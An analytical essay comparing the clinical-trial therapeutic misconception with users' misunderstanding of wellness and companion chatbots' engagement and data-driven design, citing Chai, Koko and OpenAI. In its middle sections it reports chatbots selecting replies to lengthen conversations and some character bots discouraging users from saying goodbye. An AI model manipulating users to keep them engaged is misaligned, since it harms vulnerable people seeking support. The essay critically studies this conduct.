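# Engagement and data collection as hidden purposes of wellness chatbots

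## The therapeutic misconception in medical research

People who take part in medical research often make a mistake called the therapeutic misconception. They believe that the doctors running a study choose each treatment for the good of the person who receives it, as a family doctor would, when the study exists to answer a scientific question. Bioethicists have worried about this since the 1980s, mainly because a person who thinks she is agreeing to treatment has not clearly consented to an experiment. Some critics of wellness and companion chatbots now argue that users make a similar mistake about products that depend on subscriptions, repeated use and personal data.

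The term "therapeutic misconception" dates from 1982, when Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz reported on interviews with patients who had joined psychiatric trials. Researchers in those trials assigned drugs at random, gave some people a placebo (an inactive pill) or no treatment, and hid the assignments from both patients and doctors. Many participants did not understand this. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill et al., 2007) reports that they often believed they had been given their medication because it was the best one for them personally. Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz wrote that participants who make this error assume decisions about care are made "solely with their benefit in mind" (quoted in Dunn and Palmer, 2017, *When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates’ or Subjects’ Decision Making*).

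Five years later, Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues (1987) gave a fuller account in *False hopes and best data*. They drew partly on interviews with 88 psychiatric patients who had just consented to join a study. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report on a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, lists the results: 60% did not know about the random assignment, 50% believed that doctors would adjust their dose to their clinical needs, 44% did not recognize that they might get a placebo, and 40% expected to be assigned to a group based on their needs.

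Two of the interviews show how the mistake works. A 25-year-old woman with a high school education had agreed to join a placebo-controlled trial. She thought the placebo would go only to people who "might not need medication", a sensible guess if she assumed that a doctor would choose each patient's treatment. The other woman, also 25 and college-educated, had joined a trial comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She described the three groups without prompting and knew that assignment would be random and double-blind. But when the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she said she had no idea and hoped it wasn't by chance. She could define "random" correctly, as a lottery in which one patient gets one thing and the next patient another, but after thinking aloud she decided that this study probably did not work that way.

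The second woman knew all the facts but did not apply them to herself. Appelbaum and colleagues often found that people who could explain randomization, blinding and placebos still expected to receive whichever treatment was most likely to help them.

### Why a trial cannot follow the principle of personal care

In ordinary medicine, a doctor owes her loyalty to the patient and fits the treatment to that patient's needs. Bioethicists call this the principle of personal care. A doctor who runs a trial must also protect the validity of the data, as Grisso (2002) explains in *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception*. Several standard techniques protect validity but somewhat compromise personal care.

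Randomization assigns patients to treatments by chance. If doctors chose instead, and gave a new drug mostly to their sickest patients, the drug would look less effective than it is. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. But it also means that nobody chooses a treatment to suit the individual patient.

Many illnesses ease without treatment, and people often feel better because they expect to. Researchers therefore give a comparison group an inert placebo and measure how much better people do on the drug. Someone in the placebo group may go without a drug that a doctor would have prescribed outside the trial.

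A doctor in a clinic raises the dose when a drug isn't working, lowers it when the side effects are bad, and adds a second drug if the first isn't enough. A trial's protocol typically fixes the dose and schedule in advance and may forbid other medicines, because researchers could not say what they had tested if every patient ended up on a different regimen. Some protocols are stricter than others. Grisso's checklist for analyzing consent forms has separate entries for trials that let doctors change a dose whenever a patient tolerates it badly and trials that allow this only in severe cases.

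Blinding hides which treatment each patient is receiving, because a doctor who knows that her patient is on the new drug may see the improvement she hopes for, and a patient who knows may report it. But this means the doctor can't use that information in the patient's care. Many trials also require blood tests or scans that serve the study and don't benefit the patient.

The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission wrote in 2001 that participants can reasonably expect good clinical care during research, but are mistaken if they think the purpose of the trial is to treat them. Appelbaum has argued, in a passage that Dunn and Palmer quote, that researchers are permitted to depart from personal care partly because the participant knowingly gives up a claim to the doctor's undivided loyalty. If a participant does not realize she has given up this claim, her consent is not valid.

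### What counts as the misconception

Researchers have defined the therapeutic misconception in different ways. Lidz and Appelbaum (2002), in *The therapeutic misconception*, applied the term to people who wrongly attribute a therapeutic intent to a trial's procedures. Others included any exaggerated hope of benefit. In September 2005, scholars including several who had disagreed in print met at the University of North Carolina to settle on a definition. Under the one that Henderson and colleagues published two years later, a person has the misconception if she does not understand that the "defining purpose" of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge, whether or not participants may also benefit. Generalizable knowledge means findings that hold for patients outside the study.

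To make the definition measurable, they drafted five dimensions of research that a participant should understand:

1. Scientific purpose: researchers want to learn whether an intervention is safe and effective, so that doctors may use it for future patients.
2. Study procedures: some tests and procedures serve only or mainly to produce knowledge, and the participant's care does not require them.
3. Uncertainty: researchers often know less about the risks and benefits than a doctor knows about a standard treatment.
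4. Adherence to protocol: a strict plan typically governs dose, timing and the use of other drugs.
5. Clinician as investigator: the doctor in a trial is also investigating whether the intervention is safe and works.

The group could not agree on whether a study can also aim to help its participants. They tried out a questionnaire item that asked whether the purpose is only to help the patients enrolled, to help both them and future patients, or only to help future patients. Everyone rejected the first answer. Some held that only the third is right, because a trial is not treatment and any benefit to participants is a consequence of the research, not its aim. Others defended the second, arguing that research and care overlap in practice and that a doctor can offer an experimental drug both to learn about it and because it is a reasonable option for the patient. Practicing doctors disagree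 too. In a survey of American oncologists that Henderson and colleagues cite, 20% thought the main societal purpose of research was to ensure state-of-the-art therapy for the people in it.

Henderson and colleagues got around the impasse with the word "defining." A participant can believe that a study also aims to help her without having the misconception, as long as she understands that producing knowledge is what makes it research. They also point out that even a participant who benefits may be wronged if she lacked information essential to her decision, which ethicists call a dignitary injury.

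Their definition does not include overestimating the benefits. Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, had already argued for distinguishing this error from the therapeutic misconception, using three invented patients with advanced colon cancer. All three want to join the same phase I trial, an early study meant to find the highest dose people can tolerate. Earlier trials of this kind suggest a 5% chance of benefit.

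Mark has the therapeutic misconception because he thinks that the trial will find out how well the drug shrinks his tumor and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. Susan states the trial's purpose correctly and has considered that her dose might be too low to work or high enough to make her very ill, but she puts her chance of benefit at around 30%, an error Horng and Grady call therapeutic misestimation. Thomas knows both the purpose and the odds, and hopes to be among the 5% who benefit. This is therapeutic optimism, and Horng and Grady see nothing wrong with it.

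An error like Susan's matters when it is large or concerns something the person especially cares about. Horng and Grady give the example of a cellist who expects a 10% risk of hearing loss when the real figure is 90%. Mark's error is more basic, because he is deciding about something other than the trial on offer, and they consider it "rarely tolerable". They think researchers may sometimes accept it if efforts to correct it have failed and either the trial closely resembles ordinary care, as a late-stage comparison of a new drug with the standard one often does, or the participant stands a good chance of benefiting. They add that nobody should encourage the mistake, even where it might be tolerable or might do the patient good.

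### How common it is, and why

When the first results came out, some researchers objected that psychiatric patients could be expected to get confused. Lidz, Appelbaum and Grisso then led a project that covered cancer, heart disease, arthritis, asthma and depression, among other conditions. Interviewers usually met participants on the day they consented, and participants averaged more than 14 years of schooling.

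*Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2004) reports the project's best-known result. The researchers sorted every risk or disadvantage that 155 people in 40 trials mentioned. Although the interviewers asked directly, 23.9% named none. Another 2.6% mentioned only incidental nuisances such as a long drive, 14.2% only the drawbacks of standard treatment, and 45.8% the drawbacks of the experimental treatment, usually side effects. Only 13.5%, or about 21 people, named any disadvantage of the research design itself, such as randomization, placebos, blinding or a restrictive protocol.

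The other 86.5% did not necessarily all have the misconception. Someone may know that her drug will be chosen by chance and see no disadvantage in that, particularly if both drugs look equally good to her. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (Dunn, Palmer and colleagues, 2006) gives a more direct count from the same project, covering 225 people in 44 trials. It found that 31% wrongly believed their treatment would be individualized, 51% held an unreasonable belief about benefit, and 62% held at least one of these beliefs. From the published numbers, about half of that 62% qualified on benefit alone, and the 2007 definition would probably not count all of them. The raters did use a fairly strict standard, though, marking a hope as unreasonable only if it was medically impossible or inconsistent with the study's design.

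The same thing happens with a ten-item questionnaire that Appelbaum, Lidz and others published in 2012. According to Psychiatric News, about half of the trial participants showed some sign of the misconception, but only 15% did on the questions about the study's purpose, the part closest to the 2007 definition.

Kim, Wilson and De Vries (2015), in *Could the high prevalence of therapeutic misconception partly be a measurement problem?*, suspected that much of the measured misconception comes from how people interpret the question. A patient asked about the purpose of a study might answer with her own purpose in joining it. They gave laypeople online a description of an early trial for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and checked how each person had interpreted the question. Only 2.5% of those who read it as intended showed the misconception, and 91.4% of those who seemed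 to show it had read the question differently.

This is a serious objection to the survey figures, but the people in Kim's sample were only reading about a trial and had no illness at stake in it. In *How not to test the prevalence of therapeutic misconception*, Appelbaum answered a later study by the same group by citing dozens of studies from around the world, many with rates near or above 50%. He also reported that people from a list of those interested in joining research showed clearly less misconception than people newly recruited from a clinic, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is asked. Wording also can't easily explain the results of the longer interviews. When Dunn, Palmer and colleagues asked 21 of their participants to explain their true-or-false answers, most of those who had answered wrongly had misunderstood the trial. So the misconception is real and probably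 common, but nobody has a trustworthy single figure for how common it is.

In a 2015 article that Dunn and Palmer quote, Lidz and others attribute the misconception to different frames of mind: researchers think about the trial as a scientific design, while most participants think about their own medical problem and interpret whatever they hear in terms of it. Missing information does not seem to be the cause. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues found in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) that an explanation aimed at the frame of mind can reduce the misconception. Appelbaum also blames the way researchers talk, such as avoiding the word "experiment" and giving trials names like MIRACL and PROVED, though he thinks they rarely or never deceive people on purpose. People can therefore misunderstand the purpose of medical research even when researchers have disclosed it in writing.

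### The products in question, and what HIPAA covers

Software for emotional support comes in several forms. A wellness app offers help with mood, stress or sleep without being regulated as medical treatment, and many, such as Wysa, now include a chatbot. A companion chatbot such as Replika offers an ongoing friendship, romance or other personal relationship. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and does all kinds of tasks, but many people also confide in it. An online therapy platform such as BetterHelp connects customers with licensed human therapists by message, phone or video.

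The main US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), normally protects a psychologist's note about a patient's panic attacks but not the same words typed into a companion chatbot. Protection depends on who holds the information, however sensitive it is. HIPAA binds insurers, health providers that handle billing and similar transactions electronically, and the contractors that process patient records for them.

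Of these products, HIPAA usually covers only the online therapy platform. On that platform, it generally covers the therapist's clinical records but may not cover information the company collects before therapy starts, such as answers to a sign-up questionnaire. Consumer wellness apps, companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants are usually not covered unless a hospital or insurer supplies the product to its patients under contract. Other laws still apply to them, including general consumer protection law and some state privacy statutes.

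## The argument that wellness apps invite the same mistake

The comparison between app users and trial participants comes down to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. A wellness app looks like care.
2. Its designers make their decisions to serve another aim, such as keeping subscribers.
3. Users believe that those decisions serve the user's own good.
4. The difference matters, because some users who knew about it would avoid the app or use it differently.
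5. So users who don't know about it have not properly consented.

The first premise is well supported. Companies have grown careful not to call a chatbot a therapist, but their advertising invites the comparison. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (Grodniewicz and Hohol, 2023) gives the example of Woebot, a chatbot that led users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to question distorted thoughts. Woebot's website presented it as "your personal mental health ally" and promised no appointments or waiting rooms, which implies a comparison with visiting a therapist. The makers of another chatbot, Tess, advertised it as 98% cheaper than face-to-face therapy. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested five mental health apps with a Stanford laboratory and noted that makers of such apps often cite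 clinical expertise and evidence-based methods. People use the consumer versions without a clinician's oversight.

The premise fits other products less well. Replika is marketed as a friend and ChatGPT as a general assistant. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight people also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work, school or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. No company had offered these people therapy, so if the product looked like care to them, it was because the chatbot was patient, affirming and available at any hour.

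### Four meanings of "purpose"

The word "purpose" can mean four things here. The stated purpose is what the company says the product is for. The revenue source is what pays for it. The design target is what the designers measure and try to increase. The result is what happens to users.

A company could say its chatbot reduces anxiety, depend on subscriptions for its income, choose whichever version of a reminder keeps more subscribers, and still leave most of its users somewhat calmer. No one can identify the app's "real" purpose without first saying what they mean by "purpose."

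An app looks like care mainly because of its stated purpose. The premise about designers' decisions concerns the design target. The revenue source is reasonable evidence of that target, but two companies that both earn their revenue from subscriptions can still design for different things. The premise about users' beliefs also concerns the design target. Someone who pays $75 a year knows the revenue source but may still assume that the app sends reminders when she needs them. The fourth premise concerns whether knowing about the gap between the stated purpose and the design target would change what people do.

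None of the premises depends on whether the app helped the user, so the argument can apply even to someone it did help, just as Henderson and colleagues thought that a trial could wrong a participant who benefited from it. A bad result also proves little about an app's purpose, since an app meant to help people can fail to do so.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that the makers of general-purpose chatbots optimize for engagement, but they interviewed users, who can describe how the products feel to use but seldom see the design targets directly. Better evidence comes from Chai Research, which has published its methods. The company runs an app on which people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the app's developers, calls engagement and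 entertainment "the critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot.

The researchers automatically labeled each chatbot reply in a large set of past conversations as engaging or not. Under the simplest rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a reply was to be engaging, given the conversation so far. When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, the reward model scored each one, and the user saw only the highest-scoring reply. In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without the reward model.

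The developers also tried labels based on star ratings and on requests for a different reply, which come closer to measuring satisfaction. None of the labels measured how people felt after they closed the app. A second paper from the company, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), compares chatbots by the average time each visitor spends with them, on the grounds that retention may not match what the developers want to know.

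So Chai's design target is on record. But people use Chai for entertainment, and few could claim to have mistaken it for a clinic. The clearest evidence for the second premise therefore concerns a product for which the first premise is weak. A critic needs the same kind of evidence about a wellness app to make the full argument against it.

Surveys could test the premise about users' beliefs, but it can't be true of everyone. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said that companies "want increased engagement", and another compared the questions at the end of each reply to social media techniques. *A bridge, not a destination*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, also found commenters openly uneasy about companies' commercial interests.

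Participants who understood the commercial motive reacted in different ways. One had learned that some character chatbots try to keep users from saying goodbye, and said this had started to push them away from those platforms. Another reasoned that if companies were going to use her data regardless, she might as well get some benefit from it. Vecchione and colleagues attribute the second attitude to a lack of alternatives. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate from BetterHelp. People in that position may be making a poor choice among bad options, but they do not have a misconception, and explaining the company's aims would change little.

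### How closely an app resembles a trial

The five things that Henderson and colleagues thought a trial participant should understand give a more detailed test of the analogy.

| Dimension | In a trial | In a wellness app | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Researchers want knowledge for future patients | Designers may want engagement, income or data | Partial: knowledge defines research, but no single aim defines apps |
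| Procedures | Some tests serve only the study | Some reminders and questions may serve only the company | Good, though many features serve both sides |
| Uncertainty | Doctors know less about the new drug than about standard care | Most studies of newer chatbots involve no patients | Good, but this concerns benefit, not purpose |
| Protocol | A fixed plan limits changes to treatment | Designers can change the app whenever they like | Poor, except during experiments on users |
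| Dual role | The doctor is also an investigator | The company is both helper and seller | Partial: users usually have no clinician who owes them loyalty |

The entry on uncertainty relies on a figure from *TherapyProbe* (2026), a paper on safety testing. The paper reports that 77% of studies of mental health chatbots built on large language models (AI systems that learn to write from huge amounts of text) were limited to bench tests with scripted scenarios.

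The argument's most important weakness is in the table's row on purpose. The defining purpose of a clinical trial is to produce knowledge, so anyone who thinks otherwise is wrong. Wellness apps have no comparable defining purpose. A company could design one purely to make people better and then close their accounts. Nobody can say that a user is mistaken without first finding out what the designers of that particular app were trying to do.

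The row on dual roles raises a problem for the conclusion about consent. A trial participant gives up a claim to her doctor's undivided loyalty, but most app users never had such a claim against a software company. The conclusion therefore has to rest on the more ordinary idea that a choice is not properly informed if it depends on a false belief about something important. But while researchers have a duty to make sure participants understand, sellers do not usually have to correct every false belief their customers hold. How much blame a company deserves then depends on whether it caused the false belief, which is why the argument depends on the premise that the app looks like care.

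### Misunderstanding the purpose and overestimating the chatbot

Writers on chatbots already use the phrase "therapeutic misconception", but usually for a different mistake. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) applies it to people who underestimate the limits of a mental health chatbot and overestimate its ability to give therapeutic support.

The main example is an invented patient called Jane, who has depression and anxiety and travels about two hours each week to see her therapist. When she loses her job, the therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month. It will ask about Jane's mood every day, offer CBT exercises when she seems distressed, and send the therapist weekly reports and alerts about any major change. Jane will see the therapist only when necessary.

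For the first month Jane feels much better, and she tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Later, under stress from a new job, she reports suicidal thoughts. The chatbot asks her to rate her depression, recommends exercises and reading, gives her hotline numbers and notifies the therapist, who calls her. Jane complains that the chatbot's responses were limited and that it couldn't give her proper care. The therapist had told her that the chatbot would support her therapy, but Jane had expected the same benefits from it as from a person.

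Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe four routes to this misconception. The first is marketing. Woebot's website stated that the US Food and Drug Administration had not evaluated the product and that it should not replace clinical care, but added that traditional care "is not always there when it's needed". Grodniewicz and Hohol identify a common fallacy in such marketing, which they call the efficacy overflow argument. It holds that a chatbot is evidence-based because it uses the principles of CBT and there is good evidence for CBT. That evidence came from treatment by trained therapists over many sessions, so it does not automatically extend to software.

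The second route is what researchers call a digital therapeutic alliance, a user's sense that she and the chatbot share goals and a bond. Some Woebot users felt that it was a real person who showed concern, even though it reminded them that it was not. The third route is bias, because a chatbot trained on data from only some groups may serve other groups badly, and their members will expect help they don't get. The fourth concerns autonomy, since users may think they are managing their health independently when they are becoming more isolated and still lack proper care. A summary in The Conversation attributes the first two routes to company practices and the last two to the technology. Bias is the least convincing as a kind of misconception, because a chatbot can serve a group badly whatever its members expect.

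All four routes lead mainly to a mistake about what the chatbot can do. Nothing in Jane's story depends on her wrongly believing that the designers put her welfare first. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon do mention commercial motives twice. They note that Jane's therapist might have recommended the chatbot partly to take on more patients and earn more. They also suggest that users who trust a chatbot too much may "deny any commercial interests" on the company's part, such as selling data. But they present this denial as a possible effect of overestimating the chatbot and give no data on how often it happens.

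A user has a capability misconception if she overestimates what a chatbot can do as a therapist. She has a purpose misconception if she falsely believes that concern for her wellbeing governs an app's decisions. The 2007 definition of the therapeutic misconception, from a paper that Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon cite, covers only the purpose misconception. In Horng and Grady's cancer trial example, Mark misunderstood what the trial was for, while Susan got the odds wrong. Most writers on chatbots are worried about errors like Susan's.

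*TherapyProbe* also uses "therapeutic misconception" to mean overestimated ability, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found two articles that mention the term, both in this sense. Papers sometimes group the two errors together. *Remote Passive Sensing of Older Adults’ Activities and Function*, a paper on home monitoring, warns that people may "misconstrue the purpose or capability of the system", but its example is a mistake about capability, in which someone thinks a wearable sensor will call for help if she falls.

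A person can easily have one misconception without the other. One user may think a chatbot is as good as a psychologist while knowing that the company mostly wants her subscription. Another may know that the chatbot is a limited program that runs through CBT exercises, but assume that a clinician decided how often it should contact her. The two misconceptions also need different remedies. Woebot sometimes told users that it was not capable of really understanding what they needed. This might correct the first user, but it wouldn't explain to the second why she gets three notifications a day. As chatbots become more competent, fewer people will overestimate them, but even a very good chatbot could be designed for a goal its users know nothing about.

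The errors may be connected through money. *Chatbots and Us*, a shorter essay by Bélisle-Pipon and Khawaja, describes a "relationship misconception", in which someone believes that a companion chatbot returns their affection. It discusses CarynAI, a voice chatbot modeled on a social media influencer, which charged $1 a minute, and argues that a chatbot's profitability should not depend on exploiting either misconception. If a company earns more from users who overestimate its product, it has a reason not to correct them.

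### Objections from ordinary commerce

A human therapist who bills by the session also earns more from a client who stays, but people don't usually say that her clients have a misconception about psychotherapy.

Therapists, however, work under rules about when to stop. The Trust, which insures psychologists, quotes the American Psychological Association's ethics code, under which psychologists end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it or is unlikely to benefit. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* describes this standard as enforceable. Ontario's regulator of psychotherapists, CRPO, lists independence from therapy among the goals of treatment and requires its members to discuss stopping if the treatment doesn't work. Some therapists surely break these rules, and some probably let money influence them without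 noticing. But a client is right to believe that her therapist is supposed to act for her good, whereas someone who believes this about the designers of a consumer app usually has no comparable rule to point to. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* adds that a licensed therapist who harms a patient faces consequences that apps do not. The objection does show that payment alone is not the problem. It matters whether anything keeps the revenue source from becoming the design target.

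Another reply from commerce is that profit and benefit can coincide, which is how OpenAI defends ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), the company says that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that the product is useful. It writes that "our goals are aligned with yours," reasoning that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more of it and pay.

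This may well be right much of the time. If the two aims always led to the same decisions, the fourth premise would fail, because nobody would have a reason to use the product differently after learning about the company's aim. But return visits are an ambiguous measure, since a person may come back every day because the chatbot helps or because she has got into the habit of asking it for reassurance. The objection succeeds only to the extent that designers can tell these cases apart and act on the difference even when that means losing users.

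A more serious difficulty for the analogy is that app companies are not bound by a protocol. A trial's protocol can stop a doctor from adjusting treatment, but an app's designers can remove a feature the same day they learn it makes anxious people worse, and they can tailor the product to each user as much as they like. A trial must sometimes depart from the patient's interest to follow its protocol, so a company that departs from its users' interests can't give the same reason for what is its own choice.

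A/B tests are an important exception. In these experiments, companies randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues split new users of Chai into two groups of at least 10,000, gave only one group the reward model, and followed both for thirty days. A user who assumed Chai had picked the better chatbot for her would have made almost exactly the error that Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz found in psychiatric patients, though she had much less at stake than a patient in a drug trial.

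A final difference is that research serves the public and goes through ethics review. Even a participant who misunderstands a trial contributes to medical knowledge, and a review board has judged beforehand that the risks are reasonable. A company may keep what it learns from its users to itself, and often no outsider has reviewed its plans. This difference hardly helps the companies, because it means that their departures from the user's interest lack the justification that researchers have. However, sellers do not normally need such a justification, and people accept that a gym wants their membership fee. A mood diary also carries far less risk than an experimental cancer drug, and risk is the main reason that review boards exist. Some companies also share their findings. Irvine and colleagues published their results and released anonymized user conversations, although their findings were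 about making chatbots more engaging.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a woman pays for a wellness app and it helps her, which is quite likely. Grodniewicz and Hohol cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials in which conversational programs reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, particularly in the short term. *The big issue*, an article from the British counselors' association BACP, reports that Therabot, a chatbot from researchers at Dartmouth College, reduced symptoms by 51% in users with depression. Therabot shows that such a tool can work, but because it is a university project, it doesn't show that a company under pressure to keep subscribers will build one that does.

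If the woman understands that the company wants both her recovery and her money, she has no misconception. If she thinks the evening reminder is timed to do her the most good, but the designers chose the hour because fewer people canceled, she has a purpose misconception even though she is better off. Her complaint is small. If she had known this, she might have switched the reminder off, or kept it and thought of it as advertising. The argument applies to her, but that doesn't mean anyone has done her serious harm.

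A charity with a free app has no subscribers to keep, but its designers might still chase user numbers to impress donors. Lauren Brendle, a former crisis-line counselor, launched the non-profit therapy chatbot Em x Archii in March 2023, and about 20,000 people had tried it by the time Semafor published *Startups are using ChatGPT to meet soaring demand for chatbot therapy*. The chatbot relied on OpenAI's technology and kept data about users' conversations. Brendle was working on a journaling feature that would draw prompts from earlier sessions, so a user who assumed that the app stored her words for her own benefit could have been at least partly right.

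Brendle's old job complicates the second premise in another way. The crisis line allowed at most 30 minutes for someone in crisis, and many people were often waiting. A counselor who ended a call on time was acting partly for the people still waiting. Care always involves some rationing, and it would be odd to conclude from this that callers had a purpose misconception. The argument is stronger if "another aim" means an aim outside care, such as income, rather than the needs of other people seeking help.

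Koko's case comes closest to medical research. Koko is a free service on which people, most of them adolescents, post about their troubles and other users write encouraging replies. In October 2022 the company let these helpers ask a bot for a draft written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject it. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test reached about 4,000 people and produced 30,000 messages.

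Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that users had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved, but "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn’t work." Many readers concluded that Koko had not told its users about the AI. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the company had not informed people first. Morris then explained that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. New Scientist updated its report, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include his statement that the messages carried a note saying "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The helpers also saw a disclaimer, beginning "I’m just a robot", but the journalist Ian Graber-Stiehl reports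 that they did not know GPT-3 was writing the suggestions.

No ethics board reviewed the test. Morris said it was exempt from informed consent, and Gizmodo reports that a private company outside a formal medical setting did not need a board's approval. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that people who seek this kind of support are vulnerable and that companies should disclose more than usual. Motherboard later reported on a separate Koko experiment in suicide prevention. The researchers had run it as "nonhuman subjects research", which gave participants fewer safety and privacy protections. Morris defended the study's design, but experts Motherboard consulted called it anything from "distasteful" to "inexcusable".

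Koko's test of AI-assisted messages may well have helped some of the people who received them. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes a study of peer supporters in which recipients rated AI-assisted messages 20% more empathetic, and nearly half preferred them to messages people wrote alone. Koko also doesn't seem to have been pursuing engagement. The test produced faster replies and better ratings, but Koko ended it after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile" to Morris.

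Koko's users may not have understood that they were in an experiment. They could read a note saying that a bot had helped write a message without learning that the company was testing an unproven method and comparing their ratings with other people's. If a teenager read the note and assumed that Koko had added the bot because it already knew the bot would help her, her mistake would have been very close to the original therapeutic misconception, even with no subscription or advertising involved.

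## When keeping users serves them and when it does not

OpenAI defended ChatGPT by arguing that people return to a product that helps them. Whether this holds for a wellness chatbot depends on what the company counts as returning and how it earns money when people do.

Engagement is any measured use of a product, such as sessions, messages or minutes. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product, or still paying for it, after a given time. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) took everyone who installed an app and opened it that day, and calculated the percentage who opened it on each of the next 30 days. This is a strict count, since someone who opens a meditation app on days 28, 29 and 31 is not counted on day 30. Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period. A service that keeps 95% of its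 subscribers each month has a monthly churn of 5%. Most people who leave a free app don't tell the company, so it has to choose how long someone must be inactive before it counts them as gone.

A subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer opens the app every day or never, so the company profits from preventing cancellations. Use matters indirectly, because people who never open an app eventually notice the charge and may cancel. Very heavy use can even cost the company money if the chatbot runs on a large language model, since every reply takes computing power.

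With in-app purchases, the company earns money when a user buys something, such as extra messages or a locked course. The best time to make the offer is when the user most wants it, which for an emotional support app may be on a bad night. With advertising, the company earns more when users spend longer on screen and when it knows more about them. Other things being equal, an advertiser-funded chatbot earns more from a lonely person who talks for two hours than from someone who gets what she needs in five minutes.

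Companies don't always follow these incentives. Baumel and colleagues compared free-to-install apps with and without in-app purchases and found no significant difference in how often people opened them or how long they kept using them. But the data come from 2017 and 2018, and "in-app purchases" can cover anything from a monthly subscription to a single meditation.

### What a subscriber is worth

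Lifetime value is the income a company expects from one customer before that customer leaves. Saylor Academy's *Customer Lifetime Value* gives a simple formula for subscriptions:

lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

The margin, m, is what remains of a subscriber's monthly payment after the cost of serving them. If the monthly churn is c, a new subscriber pays in the first month, pays in the second with probability 1 − c, in the third with probability (1 − c)², and so on. The expected total margin is m + m(1 − c) + m(1 − c)² + …, which equals m ÷ c.

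Suppose an app makes a margin of $10 a month per subscriber. With 10% monthly churn, the average subscriber stays ten months and is worth $100. If the company cuts churn to 5%, the average subscriber is worth $200. Suppose a woman subscribes during a bad winter, does the exercises, recovers and cancels after three months. The company has made $30 from her, the same as it makes from someone who quits after three months because the app was useless.

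Marketing Dictionary's *Customer Lifetime Value* describes lifetime value as an upper limit on what a firm would spend to acquire a customer. If this app spends $50 on advertising for each new subscriber, it loses $20 on the woman who recovered. A rival whose subscribers stay longer can afford more advertising and will probably grow faster, even if nobody at either company wants users to stay unwell.

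The formula assumes that margin and churn stay constant, every subscriber is equally likely to leave, people who leave never return, the company counts future margin indefinitely, and a dollar in five years is worth as much as a dollar today. Marketing Dictionary uses a version that discounts future payments: margin × retention ÷ (1 + discount rate − retention). It also counts the first payment at the end of the first month, and only if the customer stays that long. With no discounting, the two values become $90 and $190, each lower by one month's margin. With a discount rate of 1% a month, they fall to about $82 and $158, so halving churn still nearly doubles the value.

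It is a mistake to assume that all customers are equally likely to leave, because a few loyal customers can hide the many who leave right away. The investor Tunguz cites a finding that companies' estimates of customer lifetime value can be more than double the actual value.

For a wellness app, though, I'd single out no assumption above the one about people never returning.

Depression often comes back, so the woman who left in spring may subscribe again next winter. She may also recommend the chatbot to a friend. If the friend becomes an average subscriber at 10% churn, the woman's first three months and the friend's subscription together bring in $130, more than the average subscriber does. A company can therefore do well by helping people recover, provided it can wait for them to come back or recommend the chatbot, and can tell that its help was the reason. It will see cancellations in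 the next month's accounts, but it may never learn about a recommendation.

### Most people leave too early

Makers of mental health apps usually struggle to keep users, though critics of retention tend to focus on compulsive use. Baumel and colleagues studied 93 Android apps with at least 10,000 installs each, including Woebot and Wysa, and had retention data for 59. At the median, 69.4% of new users opened the app the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. They also cite an earlier study of MoodGym, a free website for depression, in which fewer than 1% of users completed every module.

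Self-help depends on practice. Someone who deletes a CBT program on the third day has probably not learned to question a distorted thought, however good the later lessons are. A designer who adds a reminder may be doing much the same thing as a therapist who calls a client after a missed appointment.

Abandonment figures depend heavily on whom researchers count. *Did Usage of Mental Health Apps Change during COVID-19?* reports that 37% of users in 2019 and 31% in 2020 used their apps for 21 days from their start date. Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2025) note in *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* that as many as 70% of clinical trial participants stop within a few weeks, even though they have agreed to take part and staff follow them up.

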